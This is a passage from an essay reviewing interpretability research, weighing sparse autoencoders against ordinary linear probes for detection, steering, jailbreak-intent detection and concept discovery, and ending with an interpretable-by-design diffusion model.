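Another experiment by Wu and colleagues is harder to explain as good classification alone. They fitted one affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) to translate ReFT-r1 vectors from the 2B model to the 9B model, leaving out the 500 test concepts. On those concepts, the translated vectors scored 0.974 for detection and 0.541 for steering, compared with 0.966 and 0.630 for vectors trained directly in the 9B model. The two models evidently arrange many concepts in similar ways. However, they belong to the same family, and the experiment has no random-network control to show how much of the similarity comes from training.

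### A partial rebuttal on steering

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that bad labels had also lowered the sparse autoencoders' steering scores. They relabelled Gemma Scope entries using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with topics such as "baseball". They gave an entry a tag if it was often active in posts with that tag and seldom active in others. They removed rare tags, as well as entries that seemed to have little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches.

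With these labels, steering in Gemma 2 9B came close to the LoRA score from AxBench on several forums but remained below prompting. Dropping the filter for effects on the output made only a modest difference, so entries chosen mainly for detecting a topic could usually steer towards it too. This is closer to what the hypothesis predicts than any of the original autoencoder results.

The comparison with LoRA is indirect. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the earlier paper, where the method had to handle a given list of concepts, while their own pipeline chose the concepts that matched its entries best. Prompting also did better on the new labels than on the old ones, perhaps because the new labels were simpler. To test whether simpler labels explained the improvement, they looked at the score for including the concept and found that autoencoder steering had nearly caught up with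 prompting. This suggests that better labels helped, but it doesn't show that autoencoders would match LoRA on the same concepts.

The scoring is also uncertain. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the language model judging the answers gave a concept score of 0 to some that clearly matched the requested topic. They describe steering with these entries as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

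### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

A dictionary of concepts might also make probes easier to train. If one entry already tracks a concept, a probe restricted to a few entries should need fewer examples and be less likely to learn something irrelevant.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence implies another. They used activations from Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments with Llama 3.1 8B. The autoencoder probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 entries whose average activity differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

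Besides comparing probe scores, one study measured how well a practitioner would do by trying several methods, picking the one that does best on validation data, and then using it on new data. By this test, an autoencoder probe is worth having if adding it to the practitioner's options improves the final result. This design prevents researchers from trying many autoencoders and reporting whichever did best on the test data.

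With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance on new data fell slightly. The team then tried four harder conditions:

- Between 2 and 1,024 training examples: no meaningful improvement.
- Between 5% and 95% of examples in the positive class: no meaningful improvement.
- Up to half of the training labels flipped: the autoencoder probe did worse than logistic regression.
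- Test data of a different kind from the training data (eight datasets): the autoencoder probe often did worse than logistic regression.

One of the eight shows how an entry with a clear meaning can fail. The task was to say whether a text contained the phrase "living room". A single entry scored an area under the ROC curve of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French. The entry responded to the English phrase but not at all to the French one, so its label, "mentions of living rooms", was too general.

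An earlier study at Anthropic had found a small advantage for autoencoder probes. Kantamneni and colleagues could reproduce a similar advantage by using a weak baseline. When autoencoder probes used every token of a text and ordinary probes used only the last one, the autoencoder probes did better on 19.6% of 60 datasets. This fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every token.

Even a perfect dictionary might not have changed these results much. If each entry's strength is a linear reading bᵢ·h, a linear probe with weights wᵢ on the entries computes

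Σ wᵢ(bᵢ·h) = (Σ wᵢbᵢ)·h,

which is just another linear probe on h. With enough data, logistic regression can find it without the dictionary. Real encoders also set negative readings to zero, so the equality is not exact, but the main benefit has to come from restricting the probe to a few good entries. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that this benefit could be mild even with the model's true features. Their result is therefore evidence against one use of sparse autoencoders, and only weak evidence about whether the dictionaries are correct.

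They also compared eight autoencoder designs and found that newer ones did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Newer designs do reconstruct activations better. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, suggests that reconstruction may be a poor guide to usefulness.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had a similarly disappointing result. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests and tested them on jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) absent from the training data. The team expected probes built on a few autoencoder entries to pick up fewer accidental patterns and so handle unfamiliar jailbreaks better. These probes did worse than ordinary linear probes, which were nearly perfect and took little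 compute.

The team decided to lower the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders for now. Most of its members had helped build Gemma Scope, so they had little reason to want this outcome. Two of them also worked on the study of 113 datasets, so the two negative results are less independent than they might appear.

The result is little evidence against the linear representation hypothesis, since the winning method was itself linear. If harmful intent had a stable direction, we would expect a linear probe to keep working on new jailbreaks, as this one did. But a classifier can also generalise without such a direction, so the probe's success does not establish that one exists.

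### Concepts nobody thought to list

All of these tests used concepts that someone had named in advance. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are the wrong tool for working with known concepts. Researchers need labelled examples to train a probe, so they must already know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidate concepts without needing labels. An auditor could search that list for unsuspected influences on a model's decisions, and a medical researcher could look for unsuspected predictors of illness.

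They argue from published results that the negative findings come from tasks with known concepts, while recent positive findings come from using autoencoders to discover unknown ones. This explains why both kinds of result can be right, but it doesn't show that autoencoders discover more than other methods would. Showing that requires comparing them with a baseline on discovery tasks too.

Kantamneni and colleagues give two small examples that include such a baseline. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, an autoencoder entry for ungrammatical text often did not match the labels, and many of the labels turned out to be wrong. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, a useful entry responded mainly to punctuation. This led the researchers to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space, so a classifier could succeed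 without learning anything about style.

Ordinary logistic regression could have revealed both problems. The researchers also found mislabelled sentences by looking at where it confidently disagreed with the grammar labels, and when they ran the other classifier over 2.8 million tokens of text, it responded most to punctuation. But they ran these checks after learning from the autoencoder what to look for. The grammar entry was still more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, where three language models voted on the correct answers.

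A method doesn't need to be as reliable for discovery as for detection or steering, because people can check its leads directly. If an autoencoder leads someone to suspect that final full stops reveal the answer, they can count the full stops, and the count is correct whether or not the autoencoder found a true feature of the model. A wrong lead wastes some time, but a missed one is more serious, because autoencoders trained from different seeds find partly different entries, so an auditor can't conclude from an unsuccessful search that nothing is there.

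### Tests with people

Benchmarks like these don't measure whether an explanation helps anyone. In the practitioner survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 20 of the 34 respondents wanted to understand patterns in data and 18 wanted to debug a model. Only four evaluated their explanations with a user study, and 15 said they had difficulty explaining the results to end users. The accompanying survey of papers didn't cover conferences on human–computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

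A fair comparison between the two families would give some people word scores, others a list of active concepts, and others only the model's output as an essential baseline, and then count how many of the model's mistakes each group caught. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood, so asking people which explanation they prefer would not show which one helps them more.

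### Building the directions in

A more radical response is to train the model to use chosen directions, rather than search for directions in a finished model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* on behalf of Guide Labs, which developed the model they describe. The paper's last author, Julius Adebayo, also led the 2018 tests of saliency maps on randomised networks.

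One explanation for the weaknesses of both linear methods and attribution is that nobody trained the model to make its explanations correct. For example, a sparse autoencoder's dictionary entry may help reconstruct an activation without playing any part in the model's computation. Attribution often measures sensitivity to tiny changes when a user wants to know the effect of a meaningful one.

Their model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked words. Its designers first built a list of more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents, then trained an annotator that labelled over a trillion tokens of training text. They placed a concept module just before the model's final step. In outline, the module writes the final activation as

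h = c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + … + r,

where cᵢ is the strength of concept i, eᵢ is its direction, and r contains whatever the listed concepts leave out. The score for a next word y with vector W_y is then

score(y) = c₁(e₁·W_y) + c₂(e₂·W_y) + … + r·W_y.

Each concept's contribution to the score is therefore exact, and raising cᵢ by 1 changes the score by eᵢ·W_y. The architecture guarantees this sum at one layer, whereas in an ordinary model it is a hypothesis. Masking a word also gives attribution a less arbitrary baseline than a black image, because the model was trained on inputs with masked words.

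To measure how much the module reduced performance, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without it across a thousandfold range of computing power. They report a small reduction that did not grow with scale. The module makes up 4% of the parameters in Steerling-8B. That model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

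The developer also reports that interpretability improved with scale. Larger models predicted the concept labels more accurately, passed more of each prediction through the listed concepts rather than the remainder, and had concept directions that matched their human-readable labels more closely. The developer took these measurements itself, using metrics it defined, and the model is trained partly to produce accurate concept labels. Comparing models with and without the module measures how much performance is lost by adding it, but not whether its explanations are more useful than those of a probe on an ordinary model.

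The exact sum also covers only the last step. The earlier layers compute cᵢ, and they remain as hard to interpret as those of any other language model. If the annotator mislabelled a concept, or the model learned to recognise it by some accidental clue, the sum would still be exact but the name attached to cᵢ would be wrong. The living-room entry failed this way when the texts changed language, and only tests on new kinds of text can show whether a trained concept does better.
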